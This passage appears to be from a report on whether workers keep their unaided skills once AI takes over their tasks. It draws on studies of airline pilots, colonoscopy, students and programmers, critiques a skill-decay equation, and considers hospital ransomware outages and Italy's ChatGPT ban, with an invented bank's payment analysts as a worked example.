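The experiment by Casner and colleagues gives the most detail on which skills last. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US carriers, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Each pilot spent about five hours there, including lunch, and flew the simulator around Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A second pilot sat beside them and did tasks on request but did not point out mistakes.

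To test hand control, the researchers programmed a route into the flight computer and had the pilots follow it in three ways:

- Autoflight: the autopilot flew the aircraft and the automatic throttle set its speed.
- Manual control: the pilot moved the controls, following a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and the throttle stayed automatic.
- Raw data and manual control: the pilot moved the controls and thrust levers using only the basic instruments.

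During the arrival, pilots using the autopilot strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds and more than 300 feet from 1 of 48 assigned altitudes. They missed 11 speeds and 5 altitudes under manual control, and 7 speeds and 5 altitudes with raw data. They went off course only once in the whole arrival. The differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant.

The pilots flew the final approach well by hand. They left the correct path in only 3 of 64 assignments, and each time they immediately climbed away to try again. They had more trouble with the missed approach, the busy climb that follows when a pilot cannot land, where they missed 12 of 32 speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 ever practised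 with all the automation off.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using VORs, ground radio beacons that show a receiver's direction from them. The computer normally follows the route and changes the settings at each point along it, while a pilot using VORs has to keep track of the plane's position and remember what comes next.

| Task without the flight computer | Significant errors |
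|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the equipment, but four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Someone who tests staff on separate steps of a manual procedure could easily miss this kind of failure, because it appears only when staff have to manage the whole job.

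The third test resembles silent degradation. The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made the pilot's altimeter and heading indicator give wrong readings. Other instruments in the cockpit still showed the correct altitude and heading. Finally, the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong.

| Pilots out of 16 who | Altimeter | Heading indicator | All airspeed readings |
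|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked on the problem | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many still followed the faulty instrument. When the stall warning went off, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because that training covers a few familiar failures. A firm therefore needs both an alarm for silent degradation and staff who have practised working out which of several conflicting sources to trust.

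Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no comparison group who practised VOR navigation regularly, so the study cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost. Some of the tasks may be hard for anyone at an unfamiliar airport, and a real co-pilot would have caught some of the errors. Still, all 16 pilots had trained on VORs early in their careers, and only one completed the test without an error, which is a poor result for pilots with so much experience.

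Roughly every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow the computer's work closely and lose them if they let it run. It could also be that weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate. Either way, a firm should not assume that reviewing an AI's output keeps staff able to do the work themselves.

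### Recent practice and long experience

Other researchers have found a greater loss of hand-flying skill than Casner and colleagues did. Matthew Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a doctoral study, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), and he and his colleagues published the results on recent practice in 2010. The pilots flew an approach in a simulator with one engine out, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. An examiner scored the flights, and a second examiner, who independently scored 16 of them, agreed closely.

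All 66 pilots had just passed their annual check, yet the examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but weak, meaning safe enough but not an example to others. Passing shows only that a pilot meets a minimum standard. A firm that counts everyone who passes as fully able will probably overstate its reserve.

Ebbatson found no correlation between a pilot's total flying hours and performance. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the previous month held their speed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total hours. Recent practice was related to 12 of about 70 performance measures, when three or four would be expected by chance. The average pilot had flown only three manual approaches that month, and some had flown none.

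In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach using raw data. Long-haul pilots, who land two or three times a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, who land 16 or 17 times. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. Pilots are not assigned to long-haul fleets at random, so some of the gap may have other causes, but the result fits Ebbatson's finding. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest giving long-haul crews extra training or letting them fly short routes as well.

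These results seem to conflict with those of Casner and colleagues partly because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, whereas Ebbatson, Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how accurately and smoothly pilots flew. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within the wider limits. The right measure for a human reserve depends on the minimum service. Some rustiness is acceptable if staff only have to avoid serious mistakes, but it reduces the coverage ratio if they also have to keep up a certain speed.

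People do not judge their own skill reliably. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate, although they believed they had kept a high degree of skill. In Ebbatson's study, by contrast, 77% of pilots thought automation had made them worse. Asking staff whether they could manage without AI is therefore a poor substitute for testing them without it.

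### Keeping the beacons as well as the skill

A skilled pilot still needs something to navigate by. Aircraft in the US now rely mainly on GPS, which can fail or be deliberately disrupted, so the FAA has kept a reduced network of VOR radio beacons as a backup. According to the FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)*, pilots who lose GPS should be able to fly from beacon to beacon until they leave the affected area, or land at an airport within 100 nautical miles (185 km) that has an approach that works without GPS or radar.

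According to *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025), the FAA planned to keep 594 VOR beacons in the contiguous United States and close 302. To cover the country with fewer beacons, the FAA extended the approved range of many of them at 5,000 feet above the ground from 40 nautical miles to 70. This roughly triples the area each one covers, and pilots need no new equipment.

Cost was the main reason for the closures. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's (AOPA) *NextGen won't eliminate VOR navigation altogether* explains that running both the full beacon network and the satellite-based system indefinitely would be too expensive. *Flying* reported FAA estimates that over 95% of the beacons were past their economic service life and that replacing them all would cost $1bn. Nearly 1,000 were operating at the time, so replacement would cost about $1m each, and closing 302 would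 avoid very roughly $300m. An advisory committee that included AOPA urged the FAA to keep the reduced network until at least 2045.

Lawrence (2026), in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, reported in April that the FAA had closed 215 VORs and that the programme would end in July because of funding constraints and other priorities. The FAA would keep more VORs than it had planned, but it had not settled the final number. Closing a VOR costs money because staff have to study its uses, consult the public and redraw the routes that depend on it.

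Beacons that are kept open can still fail. Most of the equipment is over 30 years old, according to Lawrence, and the FAA has no contracts to buy replacements. Its options include taking parts from some beacons to repair others. A proposal to the FAA's charting group, *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), warned in March that many VORs were out of service and that gaps in coverage remained. It proposed marking the gaps on charts because their pattern is too complicated for pilots to work out themselves. This resembles Shelby's description of a fallback that exists on paper but lacks the resources to support it.

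Pilots can lose a skill even while the equipment for it still works. None of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment practised navigating by VOR. The FAA tells pilots to make a point of flying VOR approaches without loading them into the GPS. However, the reduced VOR network mainly serves smaller private aircraft. When an airliner loses GPS, its flight computer usually works out the position from other beacons that measure distance, so its pilots need less manual skill unless that computer fails, as in the experiment. A firm should similarly test its people and their tools together. Payment analysts may remember how to screen by hand but find that the old screening software no longer opens, or that nobody has updated its list of blocked accounts.

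### What carries over to offices and hospitals

Practice during normal work should transfer well to other fields, and in some ways it is easier there than in aviation. A bank could give each analyst half a day of payments every month with the model's answers hidden, choosing quiet days as captains choose good weather. The model could then check the decisions before any money moved, so a mistake would do little harm. A radiologist could read a batch of scans before seeing the AI's findings. The bank should record how recently and how often people have worked without the model, because years in the job may be a poor guide to current skill. It should also keep practice errors out of appraisals, or people may avoid practising, as some pilots do.

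Other fields can adopt aviation's use of simulators only in part. Offices and hospitals can build a simple simulator by replaying old cases with known outcomes, which suits payment screening or reading scans. It is harder to replay a long negotiation with a customer or the care of a patient whose condition changes in response to treatment.

Pilots also have an unusually clear task. An examiner can see within seconds that an aircraft is 300 feet too low, while a loan decision takes far longer to judge. Many office jobs combine several tasks that AI has changed to different degrees, so one test of manual work will not cover every task. Pilots are also already in their seats when the automation fails, whereas analysts whose work a model has taken over may have moved to another department.

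The largest difference is enforcement. A pilot who fails a check cannot carry passengers until they have retrained and passed another test, so the airline has a reason to pay for practice. Most office workers have no licence to lose, and doctors can normally keep theirs without a yearly test of working without software. A firm can partly imitate the aviation rule by counting in its reserve only people who have recently done enough manual work to an acceptable standard. If ten of the forty payment analysts no longer qualified, the other thirty could screen 6,000 payments a day at the full rate, and the coverage ratio would fall from 133% to 100%.

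## What happens to unaided skill when AI does the work

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand before they rely on automation, but some people in offices that use AI have never done the work without it. Suppose three of the bank's payment analysts each screen 140 payments on their first day without the model, when a fully practised analyst would screen 200. One screened by hand for ten years and has slowed down since the model took over, which is deskilling. Another joined after the model arrived and never learned to work any faster, which is missed learning. The third could still screen 200 but has become used to instant answers and gives up on difficult payments, which is reduced effort.

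All three have a skill factor of 70%, below the 75% the bank needs. But the veteran needs practice, the newcomer needs proper training, and the analyst who gives up may need only a day to readjust.

People often use "deskilling" to cover lost skill, missed learning and reduced effort, but each takes a different kind of study to detect. To show lost skill, researchers have to measure experienced people without AI both before and after a period of using it, ideally alongside colleagues who never used it. To show missed learning, they have to compare people who learned with AI and people who learned without it. Reduced effort appears when people give up sooner, and researchers can distinguish it from a lasting loss only by retesting the same people later.

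### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often doctors at four Polish clinics found adenomas in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and the three months after. Once the clinics had AI, they used it only on some days, chosen at random. The main comparison covered only colonoscopies done without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience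 on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the clinics had AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

Detection fell by about a fifth. If the payment analysts slowed down by the same proportion, their coverage ratio would fall from 133% to 105%. But the true drop in detection could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, which would put the analysts' ratio anywhere from 126% to 84%. Even taken at face value, the result doesn't settle whether a reserve like the bank's would be large enough.

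The drop may also have other causes, since the study had no comparison clinics that never introduced AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, doing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they grouped ages only as under 60 and 60 or over. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

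The results from the days with AI also suggest the patients may have changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, below the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points on average. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, the rate with AI should have been around 36%.

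The clinics' separate results, partly worked out here from the published totals, raise another doubt.

| Clinic | Detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops. A clinic that has an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three whether or not it introduces AI, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the pattern. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so any drop in detection seems to have been among less dangerous adenomas.

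If the doctors did get worse, they may have looked less carefully on the days when the AI was off, rather than lost any skill. Nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period were done without AI, so these doctors had plenty of unaided practice, and three months is a short time in which to lose an ability built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

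### What later colonoscopy studies found

A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing for a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, usually doing about 100 or more colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

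| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI. Among the experienced doctors, three found more than at the start and three found less. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

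The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between, and a fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also used different measures, and the Norwegian measure would not show a decline in a doctor who started missing only the smallest adenomas. However, unlike the Polish study, the Norwegian trial did not depend on one three-month period in which the national screening programme stopped.

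*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre in Japan for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and this could hide some loss of skill. The doctors also kept working in the rooms without AI, so the study provides little evidence about people who stop unaided work altogether.

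These studies suggest that experienced staff who still do about half their work unaided are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill within a few months. They don't show what happens to an analyst who has let the model do everything for two years.

### Learners who never gain the skill

The evidence for missed learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment at a large Turkish high school, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints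 instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practiced with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more problems than students who used books, but scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Students who used a tutoring version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems than the book group and did about as well on the test. The hints prevented the harm, but solving more than twice as many practice problems did not mean these students had learned more. A firm that judges trainees by their work with AI could badly overestimate what they can do alone.

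Using AI can also reduce how much adults learn at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill programmers would need most if AI-written code failed. Some participants used the AI without learning less, for example by asking it to explain the code. The sample was small and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the result doesn't show how the two groups would compare after a year in the job.

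In a study covering a longer period, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at mathematics students before and after the release of ChatGPT. FutureEd reports that in supervised exams, the share of word problems students answered correctly fell to about 60%, from what must have been about 67%. Students' results on graphing problems, which were harder to hand to a chatbot, did not fall. The comparison is clever because a general decline in mathematics would have affected both, but the researchers could not see which students had used AI.

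### When learners gain from AI

AI does not always get in the way of learning. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result. The inexperienced doctors in Norway did no worse after using AI, although three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

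The most relevant contrary evidence comes from AI outages. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an assistant that suggested replies during chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less skilled ones gained the most. When it failed, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, which drew on the habits of the company's best agents.

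This is close to a natural dependence test, since the outages weren't timed to suit the agents. But outages were rare, which makes the estimate imprecise. The agents also stayed in charge of every conversation and could ignore suggestions, so they kept practising most of the job. The result is encouraging for a bank whose model advises its analysts, but much less so for one whose model clears payments that nobody reviews.

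In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which way of using AI matters for skill. Participants solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles for which some of them could spend points on AI help, then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. The researchers charged some people 0.1 points per request and others 0.18, to change how often they asked.

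Of the 124 people in the analysis, those without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute between the first and last phases, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. This ordering is consistent with people learning less when AI helps them, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between cheap help and none would not be statistically significant by the usual test, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. Accuracy in the last phase was about the same in all three groups, though people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no help.

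People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved slightly more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. One extra minute of independent work, out of the 20 available, went with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. People chose how long to try, so the more determined ones may have improved more anyway. Still, the result is consistent with those for the Turkish students who got hints and the support agents who ran their own chats. Having staff decide before they see the model's answer keeps checks on the model independent, and may therefore also help newcomers learn.

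### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured effort directly by letting people skip problems. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. Half or slightly more could use GPT-5, which had the solution to each problem and provided it on request. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems.

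| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could meet that cutoff by copying answers. The rule removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before the AI became available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

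Reduced effort explains only part of the gap. Even if people who had used AI would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers, perhaps because these people had copied solutions while the others were practising. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

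Participants in these experiments lost no pay for wrong or skipped answers. Payment analysts, who are supervised and could lose their jobs, would probably give up less often. Liu and colleagues also tested people only within minutes of removing the AI, so the effect could disappear by the next morning. For a human reserve, the effect may mostly lengthen mobilisation time. A bank could test this by comparing its analysts' performance in their first hour without the model with their performance on the second day.

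### How skill fades without practice

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how quickly an unused skill fades, but older research on training does. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned a task and then stopped doing it. There was almost no loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without use, average performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, which put the average person below about 92% of people fresh from training. Skill faded more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed.

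Payment screening is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so the bank has reason to worry. But a drop in standard deviations does not translate directly into a skill factor. If the standard deviation among fully practised analysts is 30 payments a day, a drop of 1.4 standard deviations takes their average from 200 to 158, or 79%, which is above the bank's 75% limit. If it is 50 payments, the average falls to 130, or 65%, which is well below the limit.

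The bank's veterans would probably lose less than this, since the meta-analysis mostly covers people who had only just learned the task. An analyst who checks the model's work every day also gets some practice. Arthur and colleagues' result is most useful as a warning about people who train once for the reserve and then never do the work.

### An equation for practice

Regular work without AI may limit the loss of skill. Using a mathematical model, Park, Kim and Han (2026) report in *The enrichment paradox* that people who do 20% of their tasks without AI, equivalent to one day a week, keep 92% more capability than they otherwise would.

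In the model, H is a person's capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill. D is the share of the work that they delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to this equation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term, α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D), represents learning, and α is its rate. Learning grows with 1 − D, the share of work that people still do themselves. It also depends on H, because people use what they already know to learn more, and on 1 − H, because someone close to full skill has little left to learn. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start to relearn, though slowly.

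The second term, βHD, represents forgetting, and β sets how fast it happens. People lose skill faster when they delegate more (higher D) and when they have more skill to lose (higher H). There is no forgetting at D = 0 and no learning at D = 1.

If D stays fixed for long enough, learning and forgetting balance and H stops changing. Leaving out ε, this happens when:

αH(1 − H)(1 − D) = βHD

Dividing both sides by αH(1 − D) gives:

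1 − H = (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

The term D/(1 − D) rises steeply as people delegate more of their work. It is 1 for someone who delegates half, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. If the model is right, the first few hours of practice therefore matter far more than later ones. The result also depends on β/α, the rate of forgetting relative to the rate of learning.

### Testing the 20% claim

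Park and colleagues estimated both rates from the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and got α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. With 20% unaided practice, D is 0.8, so:

H = 1 − (0.004/0.013) × 4 = −0.23

Capability can't be negative, so the negative result means that forgetting outpaces learning until almost nothing is left. Putting ε back into the equation gives a steady state of about 0.04. With the paper's values from real data, a person who practises one day a week therefore eventually keeps about 4% of full skill.

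The 92% figure comes from a simulation of 100 workers that used different values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03. Average capability ended at 0.159 without a practice rule and 0.305 with 20% practice, which is 92% higher but still less than a third of full skill. The bank's forty analysts would have a coverage ratio of 41%. With 40% practice, average capability reached only 0.528.

The simulation's values are harsher than the school ones, and with D fixed at 0.8 they leave a steady state of only about 0.01. The simulation probably did better because its workers delegated less than 80%. They decided how much to delegate based on how good the AI was and what their colleagues did. Park and colleagues also assumed that AI could do only 70% of the tasks. If this capped delegation at 70%, a 20% practice rule would have cut it to 56%, leaving workers to do 44% of their work unaided. The equation would then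 give about 0.26, fairly close to the simulated 0.305. A bank that used the same rule for a task the model does completely would get much less practice from it.

Park and colleagues also fitted the rate of forgetting to separate studies of pilots, drivers who use satellite navigation, the Polish doctors and the Turkish students, setting α at 1 for all of them. The table shows the equation's results for each set of values.

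| Source of the values | β/α | Skill left with 20% of work unaided | Unaided share needed to keep 75% of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 0.002 | 99% | 1% |
| Satellite navigation | 0.01 | 96% | 4% |
| Colonoscopy | 0.02 | 92% | 7% |
| Turkish students | 0.047 | 81% | 16% |
| PISA scores | 0.31 | 4% | 55% |
| Simulation | 0.6 | 1% | 70% |

Depending on which row the bank picks, its analysts need to screen by hand for a couple of days a year or for most of every week. Most of this spread comes from the choice of α, which Park and colleagues did not measure in the first four cases, rather than from differences in how fast skills fade. The equation may still be a reasonable description of how practice works, but nobody can use it to set a quota until both rates have been measured for the task in question.

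### Fits to a single point

The first four values of β have a more basic problem. Park and colleagues took one decline from each study and calculated:

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

For the Polish doctors, a 21% decline over 12 weeks gives a rate of 0.02 a week. A model with one unknown can always fit one observation perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates have zero degrees of freedom, but they still count the model's ability to match all four cases in its favour.

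The 21% loss could lead to very different outcomes. If the doctors kept losing the same fraction of their remaining skill, they would have lost 64% after a year. If they kept losing the same number of percentage points each week, they would have lost 91%. If they had only started looking less carefully when the AI was off, the loss might stay at 21% or disappear. A bank planning a reserve would need to know which of these is true.

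The calculation also leaves out learning, as if the doctors had used AI for every patient, when they worked without it on nearly half. With α = 1, β = 0.02 and half the work delegated, the full equation predicts that the doctors keep 98% of their skill, not the 79% that Park and colleagues were trying to match.

Two of the other cases don't measure forgetting. The Turkish students did worse than classmates who had practised without AI, which is missed learning. For pilots, the paper treats the 38% who failed a task as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years, although the researchers had tested each pilot only once.

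The PISA fit is better, with 102 data points, but PISA tests a different group of teenagers each time, and the fit uses internet access as a stand-in for delegation. Scores may have fallen for other reasons in countries with more internet access. The fit also leaves α uncertain, with plausible values from 0.008 to 0.038. With β held at 0.004, the skill left after 20% practice ranges from 1% to 59% across those values.

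The paper's warning that lost skills are almost impossible to recover is also overstated. It says that someone starting from zero, with all AI removed, would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of full skill. Solving the equation with the simulation's values gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. That could still be a long time if a unit is a month, but the paper does not define the unit.

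### Setting a quota

None of the studies above randomly assigned experienced workers to different amounts of unaided practice, so for now a firm has to guess at a practice quota and correct it with its own measurements. A bank with forty analysts could randomly assign twenty to screen by hand one day a week for six months while the other twenty always use the model, then test everyone without it. Testing each analyst twice, a day or two apart, would help show whether a poor first result reflects reduced effort.

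If the analysts' individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the bank would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points between the groups. That is enough to distinguish a quota that keeps people at 90% of their old speed from one that lets them fall to the 75% limit, but not to choose between one day a week and one day a fortnight. Because the quota takes up working time, the bank would want to know whether a smaller one works as well, and it could pool results with other banks to find out.

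Newcomers need a separate plan. In Park and colleagues' equation, people with little skill learn slowly however much they practise, and a quota that maintains a veteran's speed will not bring a newcomer up to that speed. The bank could have new analysts screen by hand until they reach the full manual rate, and only then give them the model. Otherwise each veteran's departure shrinks the reserve, even if the list still has forty analysts.

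## How much work people have carried when systems failed

A dependence test needs plausible numbers for what happens after the AI stops. The invented bank's forty analysts can screen 8,000 of its 10,000 daily payments, or 80% of normal output, if they are all in full practice. Researchers have measured few real failures that could be used to check a figure like that. The best data come from failures of ordinary computer systems. Studies of people losing AI mostly cover software developers, over hours or weeks.

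### Hospitals after ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. A hospital under attack may lose access to its patient records, scans and drug-dispensing systems at once, and staff go back to paper. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with the hospitals' bills to Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They compared each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local market, from five weeks before the attack to five weeks after it.

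Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) quotes the final figures from the published abstract. Patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Hospitals therefore kept 76–83% of their normal volume at the worst point, so the bank's 80% looks reasonable. But hospital staff treated patients every day and were already at work when the systems failed. If the skill factor of the bank's analysts had fallen to 75%, they would keep only 60%.

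The effects also varied widely around the average, and many attacks caused little or no disruption. News reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care in only 31 of the 74. If those 31 attacks accounted for the whole fall, and all attacks counted equally, volume during those 31 would have dropped by about 41–57%. This assumption is extreme, but a test of a severe failure should probably start nearer 50% than 80%.

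The attacks on hospitals most disrupted work that relied heavily on machines. In their working paper, McGlave and colleagues found that outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44% in the first week. The attacked hospitals also received 26% fewer emergency patients by ambulance. The number of clinicians treating patients did not change noticeably compared with other hospitals, so the attacked hospitals do not seem to have coped by bringing in more clinicians.

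The results for quality of care were worse than those for volume. Among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. McGlave and colleagues focused on these patients because the hospital had admitted them before it knew about the attack, so the attack could not have affected whom it accepted. In the working paper, three to four in every hundred comparable patients normally died, so the increase would be a little over one extra death per hundred.

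That estimate depends a lot on which hospitals are used for comparison. In the working paper, the increase was 21% (just short of the usual standard of statistical significance) compared with other hospitals in the same state, and 36% compared with hospitals that ransomware hit later. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died might have died soon anyway. Even so, a test that counted only patients treated would have missed the most serious effect.

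Neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients the attacked hospitals lost. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2023). Part of the drop in volume therefore came from a decision to send work elsewhere. A firm with no neighbours to take its work would have had to do it itself or leave it undone.

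### Why losing AI could be worse

These were all failures of ordinary IT. The hospitals lost their records and images, but the doctors could still examine a patient and decide what to do. AI often replaces people's judgement as well. An analyst who screens payments every day can ring the customer and reach a decision when the bank's case files are unavailable. But if a model has been doing the screening and it fails, the analyst still has the files but may not have made such a decision for two years.

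Losing AI could be easier in one respect, because the records, phones and networks usually keep working and staff do not have to invent a paper process on the first morning. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of the job the AI had taken over. A firm might do better than the hospitals did if its model only suggests answers, but it could easily do worse if the model makes every decision.

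### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Several researchers used the ban to estimate how much software developers relied on ChatGPT. They compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with users in nearby countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied about 8,000 users in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. In the first two working days, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as before to release a finished version of their software. People may remember this as a 50% drop in output, but releases happen on only about 2% of days, and the broader measures of output showed no significant fall. Developers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

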